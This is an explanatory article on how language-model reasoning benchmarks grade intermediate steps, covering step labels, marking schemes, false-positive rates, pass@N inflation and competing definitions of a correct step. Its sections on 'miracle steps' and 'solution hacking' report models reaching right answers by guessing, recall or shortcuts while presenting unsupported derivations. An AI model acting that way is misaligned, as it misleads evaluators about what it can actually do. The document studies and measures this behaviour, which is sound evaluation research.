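# Intermediate reasoning steps in benchmarks: how they are graded and what they show about language-model reasoning

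## What benchmarks with reasoning steps contain

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare computer systems. In artificial intelligence, it combines a dataset, which holds the test questions, with a metric, which turns the number of successes and failures into a score. Raji and colleagues, whose definition in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) many later writers follow, add that people take this combination to represent some task or ability, and that a research community shares it as a way of comparing methods. Whether the score reflects that ability is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

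Many of the best-known benchmarks for language models are labeled "reasoning" benchmarks. Their usual metric is final-answer accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's last answer matches the answer key, regardless of the steps before it. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that company announcements and technical reports mostly present progress in reasoning as final-answer accuracy. Some benchmarks also include worked solutions, judgments on the individual steps that a model wrote, or rules for awarding marks, but this material does not always count toward the score.

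### Reasoning traces and written solutions

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token from the question and everything it has written so far, so it can use results it wrote down earlier. Nwadike and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this matters. A single pass through the network performs a fixed amount of computation, but harder problems need more steps. Writing down a partial result lets the model continue from it.

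Early evidence was mixed on whether models answer more accurately when they write out steps first. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on school arithmetic. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out a solution first and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, used harder competition problems and found that their models did worse when the models wrote steps before answering.

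Current reasoning models write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, a trace usually runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Outsiders often cannot read it. OpenAI withholds the raw text and offers an optional summary. According to Anthropic's corresponding guide for Claude, *Thinking*, users get at most a summary, which a different model writes.

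A written solution, unlike a reasoning trace, is the argument or proof that the model gives as its answer, for others to read and judge. Anthropic shows the two side by side for a request to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summarised trace lists three divisions in a few terse lines, with remainders 147, 21 and 0, and then the result, 21. The response starts again under a heading, names the Euclidean algorithm and explains it.

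For a calculation this short, the model's trace and its submitted solution contain the same reasoning. On a hard problem they may differ, because the model also uses the trace to try approaches and drop the ones that fail. A false start is therefore normal in a trace, but it is a mistake in a submitted proof. This distinction hardly arose in the benchmarks of 2021, because the model wrote a single text with the steps first and the answer last.

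### One problem and five responses

This invented problem illustrates what the different kinds of material do. A tank holds 120 litres of water. Someone removes a third of it, then 25% of the rest. How much is left?

A reference solution is a worked solution that comes with the benchmark. One might read: "A third of 120 is 40. That leaves 80. A quarter of 80 is 20. That leaves 60." Suppose five responses come back.

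| Response | What it writes | Final answer | Matches the key? | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 80, 20, 60, as in the reference | 60 | Yes | Sound |
| B | 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and half of 120 is 60 | 60 | Yes | Sound, by another route |
| C | A third of 120 is 30, leaving 90; 25% of 120 is 30, leaving 60 | 60 | Yes | Two errors that cancel out |
| D | 40, 80, 20, then 50 | 50 | No | Sound until the last subtraction |
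| E | Only "60" | 60 | Yes | None to judge |

Final-answer accuracy is 4 out of 5, but only A and B show sound reasoning. C is a false positive, meaning its final answer is right but its written reasoning is flawed. E is not a false positive because it contains no reasoning. Only D scores nothing, although three of its four steps are valid. A step here is whatever unit the grader judges, such as a sentence or a line of algebra. It is valid if it is true or follows from what precedes it by the rules of the subject. The grader may be a person, a language model, a scoring model trained for the job or a proof checker (a program that verifies proofs in a formal language).

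### Reference solutions, step labels and marking schemes

Two mathematics datasets from 2021 made reference solutions familiar. One is GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues built from about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The people who wrote the problems also wrote the solutions in ordinary language, and were told to explain as much of their work as they could. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and sixteen people share them equally. The solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, converts that to 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6 each.

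MATH, a harder benchmark, contains 12,500 problems from high school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. Each problem has a step-by-step solution that ends in a boxed answer. Hendrycks and colleagues, who collected the problems, saw the solutions largely as teaching material. Models trained on the solutions were 10% more accurate, in relative terms, than models trained on questions and answers alone.

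A step label is a recorded judgment on one step of a particular model-written response, whereas a reference solution is tied to the problem and exists before any model attempts it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released the best-known collection of step labels, PRM800K, with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. They first trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line, so each line counted as one step. Human labellers then marked each line positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a step that was technically valid but a poor idea.

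Labelling stopped at the first wrong step. Response D would get three positive labels and a negative one. Response C would get only one label, a negative one, so its second error, taking 25% of the wrong quantity, would not be labelled.

Lightman and colleagues wanted the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They chose to show labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers, because their scoring model had misjudged these. The collection is therefore a poor guide to how often the model that wrote the solutions went wrong. Researchers also can't use the labels to grade a new model directly, because it will write different steps.

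Step labels can be used to test a grader. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which extends step labels to science and logic, gives the system under test a problem and a solution and asks it to name the earliest wrong step, or report that there is none. The correct output is 4 for D and 1 for C. Other collections label every step. In the human-labelled part of *GRACE* (2026), a set of reasoning traces about supplied source texts, two annotators judged each step independently and a third settled their disagreements.

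A marking scheme lists what earns or loses points in a solution to a given problem. It matters most for proofs, which often have no short answer to check. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) assembled ProofBench from 145 competition problems and 435 proofs by three models. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7.

One of its problems, from the 2025 US olympiad, asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that is not a real number. The scheme gives:

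- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case;
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials must lack the same term;
- 2 points for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row;
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial cannot have all its roots real and distinct.

A proof with a flaw in that last part can get at most 5. Merely stating theorems or working through specific examples earns nothing.

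A language model drafted these schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. Ma and colleagues told the markers to treat a scheme as a detailed guide to the expected route, not as a rigid checklist. Otherwise, in the tank example, a marker using a scheme with one point each for 40, 80, 20 and 60 would give response B one point out of four. *QEDBENCH* (2026), in which 48 experts marked university-level proofs, likewise gives full credit to any logically complete proof, including one that departs from the reference solution.

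### Containing steps and grading them

GSM8K and MATH both contain worked solutions, but their usual scores depend only on the final answer. For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues take one solution from the model and check whether its final answer is correct. For MATH, a program compares the boxed answer at the end of the response with the answer key, allowing for some equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. Under this kind of scoring, the five tank responses score 80%, and C gets the same credit as A.

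Cobbe and colleagues, who built GSM8K, noted that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. The frequency varies by model and test. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) reports that, in a hand-check of a small model on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, 118 responses had incorrect reasoning, and 8 of those had the right answer.

A project built on step labels can still report its main result as final-answer accuracy. Lightman and colleagues tested their process reward model by having it choose the most promising of many solutions to each problem, then checking that solution's final answer. The chosen solution had the correct answer for 78.2% of a sample of MATH problems. This is good evidence that judging steps helps to find right answers, but it does not measure how often every step in the chosen solution was valid.

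Some newer suites test answers and reasoning separately. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces IMO-Bench, which has separate tests for short answers, full proofs and the grading of proofs. The researchers concluded from the results that, for most models, a correct short answer does not necessarily mean the mathematical reasoning was correct.

### Right answers for the right reasons

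The idea of scoring more than the answer is older than GSM8K. It developed in reading comprehension tests, after researchers found that systems could often answer without reading properly, for instance by picking any person's name when the question began with "who".

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia articles. One asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The reader learns from one article that this was Andrew Wood, and from another that he had sung in Malfunkshun. The question writers also marked the sentences that support each answer, and a joint score gives credit only when a system gets both the answer and the full set of sentences exactly right. When the relevant paragraphs were mixed with eight others, the baseline system got the exact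 answer for 45.46% of questions, but both the exact answer and the exact set of sentences for only 12.04%.

Part of that drop occurs because the measure is strict. On a sample of 1,000 questions, human workers reached only 52.30% on the same joint score, because people disagree about which sentences an answer needs.

Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) pointed out in *R4C* that picking the right sentences is also weak evidence of reasoning. In the Mother Love Bone example, a single sentence states both that "Return to Olympus" is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band, but only the second fact bears on the question. *R4C* therefore requires systems to write out a derivation, a short list of the facts that justify the answer, and supplies three reference derivations for each of 4,588 questions.

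Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues introduced EntailmentBank in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021). It contains 1,840 trees with 5,881 steps, in which trained annotators showed how known facts combine into intermediate conclusions and finally into the answer to a school science question. To score systems automatically, the researchers treated the reference tree as the only valid one, apart from changes of order. They called this an approximation, and reduced the risk of marking a valid alternative wrong by limiting the facts a system could use.

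*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) splits each of 967 questions into four sub-questions with known answers. When it reasoned in writing, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, answered each of the first three sub-questions correctly 93% to 96% of the time, and the last 80% of the time. These figures help locate failures, but the researchers chose the sub-questions and filled in the earlier answers, and a model working on its own might have divided the problem differently.

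### The question

A grader who reads the steps can distinguish response A from response C, which is impossible with an answer key alone. The grader can also see that B is right although it does not follow the reference solution. But the four valid steps in A don't show whether the model used them to reach 60. If it did, the text is a faithful trace, meaning one that reflects the information and computation the model relied on for its answer. The steps also don't show how the model would do with other numbers or with problems that don't involve tanks. The question is therefore which conclusions about a model become better supported when someone grades its steps.

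## What a right answer shows about the reasoning behind it

The argument for grading steps is that a right answer doesn't establish how a model reached it. Different procedures can produce the same answer, and some are unsound or work on few other problems. Grading only the final answer gives them all the same credit.

A difference between a model's procedure and the reference solution's is often harmless. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text. One problem was to find where the line parallel to y = 4x + 6 through the point (5, 10) crosses the y-axis. The reference solution starts from y = 4x + b and solves for b, while Minerva started from y − 10 = 4(x − 5) and simplified. Both methods are sound and give −10.

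Other procedures give the right answer only by coincidence. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. The result, 1/4, is correct. But crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the correct value is 1/2.

A procedure can be unsound, narrow (it works on only some problems of a given kind), or both. Trying whole numbers one at a time is a sound way to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, because 2 and 3 both fit and a quadratic has at most two roots. But it never finds the roots of x² − 5x + 5 = 0, which are not whole numbers. A procedure can also be unsound without being narrow. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution to a problem about a man who goes out three times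 a day and changes his face mask twice each time. To find how many masks he uses in two days, the model multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12. The quoted statement is nonsense, but the arithmetic would work for any numbers.

A grader checking each step would pass the trial-and-error solution and fail the one about masks. Step grading tests whether a particular written solution is valid, and only indirectly whether the model has a method that generalises.

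### How likely a lucky answer is

The argument matters little in practice unless unsound procedures reach right answers fairly often. One might reply that they almost never do so by luck when the answer is a long number or an algebraic expression.

Some arithmetic helps here. Take a model that solves a share *s* of problems soundly, and suppose its unsound attempts reach the right answer at a rate *q*. If sound attempts always succeed, the flawed share of its right answers is

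(1 − *s*)*q* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*).

Suppose the model solves half the problems by sound reasoning and guesses on the rest. On a multiple-choice test with six options, the chance *q* that a guess is right is 1/6, and about 14% of the model's right answers are lucky guesses. On AIME, an American math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, *q* is 1/1,000 and the share of lucky guesses falls to 0.1%.

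So the reply works against blind guessing if the answers are hard to guess, but they aren't always. For *CHAMP*, Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024) collected 270 competition problems and rewrote the proof problems to have checkable answers. For example, they replaced a request to prove that an equation has no positive integer solutions with a request to find all such solutions. Always giving the most common answer of the relevant type (number, expression, yes or no, or list) scores 33.0%.

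Unsound attempts are also rarely random guesses. Mang and colleagues had a model with 4 billion parameters answer competition problems without writing any steps, and collected its 64 most likely answers to each. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Sixty-four different numbers picked at random would include the right AIME answer about 6% of the time. This suggests that *q* is well above 1 in 1,000, though it doesn't show that the model knew the answer, because it would still have to pick one candidate out of 64.

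A long answer can even simplify a shortcut, because it makes candidates easy to check. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. Nobody could guess those primes blindly, but the model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched.

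Other errors happen not to change the answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution that needs the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model gives the sum as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part of both is 3.

In mathematics, the chance *q* that flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer is probably small. Uesato and colleagues expect wrong steps to make a right answer less likely there than in other fields. In the hand-check of a small model on GSM8K, about 7% of the responses with incorrect reasoning had the right answer. Even that rate matters on a hard test. At 7%, a model that solves 90% of the problems with sound reasoning would have flawed reasoning behind fewer than 1% of its right answers, but for a model that solves only 20% that way, the figure would be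 about 22%.

### How often right answers come with flawed steps

The early audit of Minerva fits this pattern. Lewkowycz and colleagues picked 100 random MATH problems, 20 at each of the five difficulty levels, and read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions. They estimated that 8% of its right answers on MATH came with incomplete or incorrect reasoning. At the hardest level the rate was 30%, though that figure is based on at most 20 solutions.

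Mao and colleagues found a much higher rate for GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's 2023 model, on a quarter of the CHAMP problems. It gave the right final answer to 56.7% of them but a fully correct solution to only 22.4%, so about 60% of its right answers came from solutions with a mistake. Mao and colleagues counted only objective mistakes, such as a miscalculation or a misreading of the question, and not strategies that merely looked unpromising. Some of the problems have predictable answers, such as yes or no, which may account for part of the gap.

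The "miracle steps" in the title of the study by Mang and colleagues are abrupt jumps to a correct result with no valid derivation. In one example, the model has to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies an equation. It tries two pairs, which fail. Then it writes down the right pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, checks it only for n = 1, and declares it the only solution. Jumps of this kind made up 21 of the 131 flaws that the researchers classified in the small model's right answers. The other types were:

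- inferring a general rule from a few cases (21);
- errors that do not affect the answer (15);
- operations carried out without checking that they are allowed (34);
- unproven assumptions that turn out to be true (18);
- numerical coincidences, such as the crossed-out sixes (22).

To see whether stronger models do the same, Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the small model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. GPT-5-thinking answered 29 of them correctly, 4 with flawed reasoning. Reasoning was also flawed in 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 correct answers, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the researchers chose problems that had provoked false positives, these rates don't estimate those on an ordinary test. They show that the leading models of 2025 could still reach right answers through flawed reasoning, and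 that some did so much more often than others.

Models from 2026 still produce false positives on very hard questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answer 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of questions at the limit of what models can answer. Of the 154 right answers, 24 (16%) came with at least one false step. The true rate could be noticeably higher or lower because the labels were hard to settle. A review by physicists and one by language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79% of the cases both covered, and the lead author had to decide 16 of the 24 himself.

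Ren and colleagues looked for a broader pattern they call solution hacking, in which a model reaches the right answer by search, guessing or recall instead of taking the step the problem is meant to test. Across recent models, they found it in 8.2% to 44.1% of right answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. In a preliminary analysis, the rate rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on common mathematics problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

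### Several attempts at the same problem

Researchers often let a model try a problem many times, and the way they score those attempts affects how many flawed solutions earn credit. Wang and colleagues studied this with open models from the Llama and Qwen2.5-Math families on MATH, AIME and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. None were reasoning models. Human annotators went through the solutions with right answers step by step and looked for four kinds of error:

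- A jump in reasoning leaves out essential steps. One AIME solution has seven headings that describe what to calculate, with no calculation under any of them, and then gives the correct answer, 245.
- A logical error includes an unjustified assumption. Asked for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for x from 0 to 1, a model assumed the curve's values at three points and got 17. It confirmed that this curve meets the condition, but never showed that no other curve does better.
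- A calculation error is a slip in arithmetic or algebra, like the wrong sum of cube roots.
- A conceptual error is a misunderstanding of a theorem, a definition or the problem. One model misread the notation for a tower of powers and still got its last digit right.

The annotators could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. This rule must have been hard to apply, because Wang and colleagues count the wrong sum of cube roots as a false positive even though it did not affect the answer either.

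As the number of attempts grew, accuracy rose under both automatic and human checking, but the gap between the two measures remained. On AIME, the general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a higher rate of false positives than a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion, mostly because it skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

Flawed solutions inflated pass@N the most. This measure counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem soundly but reaches the answer by a flawed route in 2% of its attempts. Its chance of credit is 2% with one attempt, 73% with 64, and over 99% with 256. A majority vote over the same attempts would seldom choose such a rare answer. When Wang and colleagues had a scoring model pick one of the N solutions, the automatic score was well below pass@N, but human checking reduced it less.

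Right answers reached by faulty reasoning, or false positives, can greatly inflate a model's score. Minerva got the right answer at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) on 84.5% of MATH problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues examined problems on which only one of the 256 attempts had the right answer and the majority vote was wrong, and estimated that 30% of those lone right answers were false positives. After correcting for false positives, they estimated that the true pass@256 was above 68%. Mang and colleagues gave their small model 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem and used a language model to check the reasoning. The small model produced at least one solution with a right answer and sound reasoning for 26.7% of the problems, about 31 percentage points below the share with at least one right answer.

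Researchers sometimes treat pass@N, the share of problems a model answers correctly at least once in N attempts, as an upper limit on what the model could do with more computing time. They reason that a perfect selector could in principle find the correct attempt. But if that attempt reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, the estimated limit is too high.

### When flawed answers change a ranking

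False positives (right answers with flawed reasoning) raise every model's score, but they change the order of models only when some models have many more of them than others. Suppose two models each attempt 100 problems. Model A gets 85 right answers, 15 of them false positives, which leaves 70 sound solutions. Model B gets 80 right answers, 4 of them false positives, which leaves 76. B therefore has more sound solutions even though A has more right answers. If A had eight or fewer false positives, it would lead on both measures.

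In the CHAMP data, four models ranked in the same order on final answers and on fully correct solutions, with GPT-4 Turbo first, followed by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Mao and colleagues concluded that final-answer accuracy may stand in for the stricter measure, at least for comparing models.

Uesato and colleagues found two models that differed mostly in their reasoning steps. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two ways. One version imitated worked solutions written by people. The other learned from those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each version answered the test problems by majority vote over 96 attempts.

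| Training method | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Learning from its own right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |

Imitation and the second method differ by only 1.2 points in final-answer accuracy. The gap grows to about 7.5 points when only right answers with no wrong step count, with imitation solving about 69% of the problems and the second method about 61%. Two raters checked many of the solutions and often disagreed. When both had to find a mistake, the step error rates were 4.8% for imitation and 7.9% for the second method. When one was enough, they were 18.0% and 31.7%. The second method also did worse when a separate scoring model chose the solution, with a wrong step in 12.4% of its right answers, against 4.4% for imitation.

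Excluding solutions that rely on a shortcut sometimes reverses the ranking of two models. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 led Kimi-K3, an open Chinese model, by 48.1% to 46.9% on final answers, but Kimi-K3 led by 41.7% to 38.0% after they removed those solutions.

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces IneqMath, a benchmark of 200 new olympiad-level inequality problems. Each problem asks for the best constant in an inequality or the correct relation between two expressions, so a program can check the answer. Language models also check each solution for conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, improper rounding and miscalculations, with a separate check for each. A solution passes overall only if its answer is right and it passes all four checks.

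Grok 3 mini had the highest final-answer accuracy of the 29 models, 71.5%, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed overall. OpenAI's o3 answered 37.0% of the problems correctly, and 21.0% of its solutions passed overall, the highest share of any model. A limit of 10,000 tokens per response may partly explain o3's low answer score. With a higher limit, its overall pass rate rose to around 31%.

### What counts as a flaw

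The measured rates range from a few percent to over 90%, and much of the spread comes from what each team counted.

| Study | What counts as a flaw | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | Incomplete or incorrect reasoning | 8% (30% at the hardest level) |
| Uesato and colleagues | An incorrect step | 11.4% or 19.8%, by training method |
| Mao and colleagues | An objective mistake | About 60% for GPT-4 Turbo |
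| Sheng and colleagues | A logical gap, a conclusion from examples, improper rounding or a miscalculation | 43% for o3, 92% for Grok 3 mini |
| Yeadon and colleagues | A false statement, but not a missing justification | 16% |
| Ren and colleagues | A shortcut in place of the step under test | 8.2% to 44.1%, by model |

The denominators vary too. In PRIME, a benchmark for graders, right answers with a flawed derivation make up 16.98% of all responses, not 16.98% of right answers.

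The main objection to these figures is that a skipped justification is weak evidence of a guess. On IneqMath, an average of 85.0% of solutions failed the check for logical gaps, and only 6.8% failed the check for miscalculations. A solver who states a bound without proving it may still know the proof, and a reasoning model may have worked it out in a trace that the graders never saw. It was fair to mark the gaps down, since Sheng and colleagues had asked for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps", but a low score for rigour does not mean that the model found its answers by luck. The same is true of the most common flaw in Mang and colleagues' classification, which is performing an operation without checking that it is allowed. Their example is dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, in a problem where x turns out to be 2.

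The definition used by Ren and colleagues is broader still and includes at least one solution that is arguably sound. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so once the model had found six consecutive primes whose product was the 32-digit number, multiplying them was enough to prove the answer correct. Ren and colleagues count the solution as a hack because it avoids the number theory that the problem was supposed to test. That is a reasonable complaint about the problem, but not a reason to call the solution invalid. Their automatic judge also agreed with human experts only about three quarters of the time.

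Part of the objection doesn't apply when errors are defined more narrowly. Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof as an error, and still found false steps in the reasoning for 16% of right answers. That is stronger evidence of a real problem than IneqMath's much larger gap. But they recorded the first false step whether or not the answer depended on it, so the 16% is not a rate of guessing.

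To learn whether a model guessed, researchers need evidence from outside the written solution. In the experiment where a model answered without writing steps, the right answer was among the 64 candidates for 83% of the problems that had produced miracle steps, and for 63% of those with other kinds of flaw. This is consistent with the model already having the answer, perhaps from memorised solutions, and giving it when the derivation failed. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

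Ren and colleagues tested this more directly by telling models not to use shortcuts and letting them decline to answer. If the models had merely left out derivations they could supply, the instruction should have turned shortcut solutions into full ones. On a set of hard mathematics problems, right answers reached by a shortcut fell from 9.4% of problems to 2.1%, but right answers with a proper derivation also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%. The models declined 27.3% of the problems. They often seem to have been unable to replace the shortcut with a derivation, although the drop in properly derived answers suggests that the instruction also led them to decline some problems they could have solved.

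## What makes a reasoning step correct

Graders can agree on every fact about a solution and still disagree about how many steps are wrong, because "correct" has several meanings. Response C to the tank problem contains two errors and still ends at 60 litres.

| Step in response C | Arithmetic | Amount of water | Relation to what comes before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A third of 120 is 30 | Wrong | Wrong: 40 litres came out | Makes a new mistake |
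| 2. That leaves 90 | Right | Wrong: 80 litres were left | Follows from step 1 |
| 3. 25% of 120 is 30 | Right | Wrong: 20 litres came out | Makes a new mistake: the problem calls for 25% of the rest |
| 4. That leaves 60 | Right | Right | Follows from steps 2 and 3 |

A grader who checks just the arithmetic would flag only step 1. A grader who compares each amount with the correct one would flag the first three steps. One who looks for new mistakes would flag steps 1 and 3, and one who rejects any step that contains or depends on a mistake would flag all four.

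### Six properties of a step

A grader may have to judge any of these:

- **Truth:** a stated fact is accurate, either in the world or according to the question and any texts supplied with it.
- **Calculation:** the arithmetic or algebra works out.
- **Logical consequence:** the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps.
- **Relevance:** the step bears on the question.
- **Non-redundancy:** the step adds something that the solution does not already contain.
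- **Sufficient justification:** the solution gives a reader enough reason to accept the step.

Whether a model's stated facts are true is a separate question from whether its conclusion follows from them. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked whether a black widow would have a use for peaches. The model writes that a black widow is a spider and that peaches are a fruit, and concludes that the spider would have a use for them. Both facts are true, but the conclusion does not follow. In another example, a model puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion follows, but the figure for Texas is wrong.

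The same false statement can also be wrong for different reasons, depending on its context. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, discuss the statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question comes with a text that gives the year as 1955, the step contradicts that text. If the earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is an incorrect inference from them.

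*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) gives an invented solution that reaches the right answer despite several kinds of flaw. In the problem, Mr. Doe buys 10 tickets at $40 each, and Mr. Benson buys 12 with 5% off each ticket after the tenth. The task is to find how much Mr. Benson pays. The solution first correctly calculates that Mr. Doe paid $400, which is irrelevant. It then contradicts itself by giving the discount per ticket as $2 and later as $0.02. Next, it miscalculates 480 − 2 × 2 as 478. The last line gives the right answer, $476, which contradicts the line before it but follows from two earlier lines that put the full price at $480 and the total discount at $4.

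According to Lee and Hockenmaier, some researchers count a step as valid only if the earlier steps imply it, while others accept any step that does not contradict them. The second requirement is weaker. The conclusion about the spider and the peaches meets it, because it contradicts neither of the facts before it, even though it does not follow from them.

Redundant steps pass most of these tests. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a redundant step as one that is valid but does not help solve the problem, such as a line that repeats the question. A dead end is less clear-cut because it adds something new. In the puzzle of making 24 from 4, 5, 6 and 7, one solution is 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. A player who starts with 5 + 6 = 11 has added correctly, but no combination of 4, 7 and 11 makes 24. Whether that first step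 counts as bad depends on whether the grader judges correctness or progress.

Judgments of usefulness are also less consistent than judgments of correctness. *PRO-Step* (2026), a method for training models that search for information before they answer, used one language model to label steps and a stronger one to audit the labels. The two models' agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), was 0.82 on steps that gave an answer, but only 0.12 on whether a reasoning step added "new useful information". Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit, so the second figure is less certain.

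A step is justified if the reader can see why it follows. If response A began with "That leaves 80", the statement would still follow from the problem, but the reader would have to work out why. Lee and Hockenmaier call this a lack of coherence and distinguish it from invalidity. How much a solution should spell out is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of "A part of something is present in that something", which the annotators of EntailmentBank treated as a necessary step but another team did not.

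Researchers have set opposite rules for steps that lack justification. Lightman and colleagues told labellers to reject a step if its computations were hard to verify. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step scoring beyond mathematics, similarly defines a step as bad if checking it takes detailed calculation or an obscure reference. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a missing justification as an error. A true formula stated without a derivation could therefore fail under the first two schemes and pass under the third.

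The names of these properties vary too. Some researchers call a step "faithful" if it is consistent with the question and the earlier steps. A step can be faithful in this sense without reflecting the model's own computation.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

A grader needs to know where a step starts and ends before judging it. In PRM800K, each line is a step. Jacovi and colleagues used a program to split answers into sentences, and Yeadon and colleagues asked models to number their own steps. These rules are easy to apply, but they make the size of a step depend on how a model writes.

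The number of correct steps depends on how the response is divided into steps. Response D contains the numbers 40, 80, 20 and 50, the last of which should be 60. If each number is a step, three of the four steps are correct. If each step covers one removal and the amount left after it, one of the two steps is correct. If the whole response is a single step, that step is incorrect.

Long reasoning traces are harder to divide into steps. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, found that splitting a trace at blank lines produced many fragments that did not make sense alone. They removed the line breaks and had a language model regroup the text by meaning, so that each step was a distinct piece of reasoning. They then used about 2,000 regrouped traces to train a 7-billion-parameter model to mark off its own steps. On AIME problems, traces averaged about 12,900 tokens in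 26 steps, or roughly 500 tokens per step. A step that long can contain several calculations, and one mistake makes the whole step wrong.

### Judging a step alone or in context

A program can check some properties of a step without context, such as whether response C is right that 25% of 120 is 30. Nwadike and colleagues recommend using mechanical checks like this wherever possible, rather than judging whether a step looks plausible. Their examples include verifying arithmetic, running a proof checker and repeating the model's calls to outside tools.

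But a grader who checked only the arithmetic would pass step 3 of response C. To see the mistake, the grader has to know that the problem calls for a quarter of the remaining water. Redundancy and logical consequence also depend on context, since a grader has to read the earlier lines to tell whether a new line repeats them or follows from them.

Once a solution contains a mistake, a grader can judge a later step by whether it is right given the solution so far or right given the original problem. Step 2 of response C is right given the solution so far but wrong given the original problem.

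Several research teams record only the first mistake in a solution, so they don't have to decide whether later steps that build on it are correct. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a model that drops a pair of brackets while simplifying a logical expression, then correctly simplifies the wrong expression. Because the correctness of such later steps was ambiguous, the researchers kept each solution only up to its first wrong step.

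In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators looked for the first "significant error", meaning a step that has incorrect reasoning or that the solver must revise before they can reach the correct solution. The paper counts every step before that error as correct. It keeps the later steps but labels them all incorrect.

A third approach is to check whether each later step depends on the mistake. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step wrong if it uses an earlier error as a "load-bearing premise", and correct if it corrects, abandons or does not rely on the error. A step that is wrong only because it inherits an error gets the label of the original error. For example, if a model hears "fifty" as "fifteen" and then correctly subtracts 5 from 15, the subtraction counts as a hearing error because its reasoning is sound.

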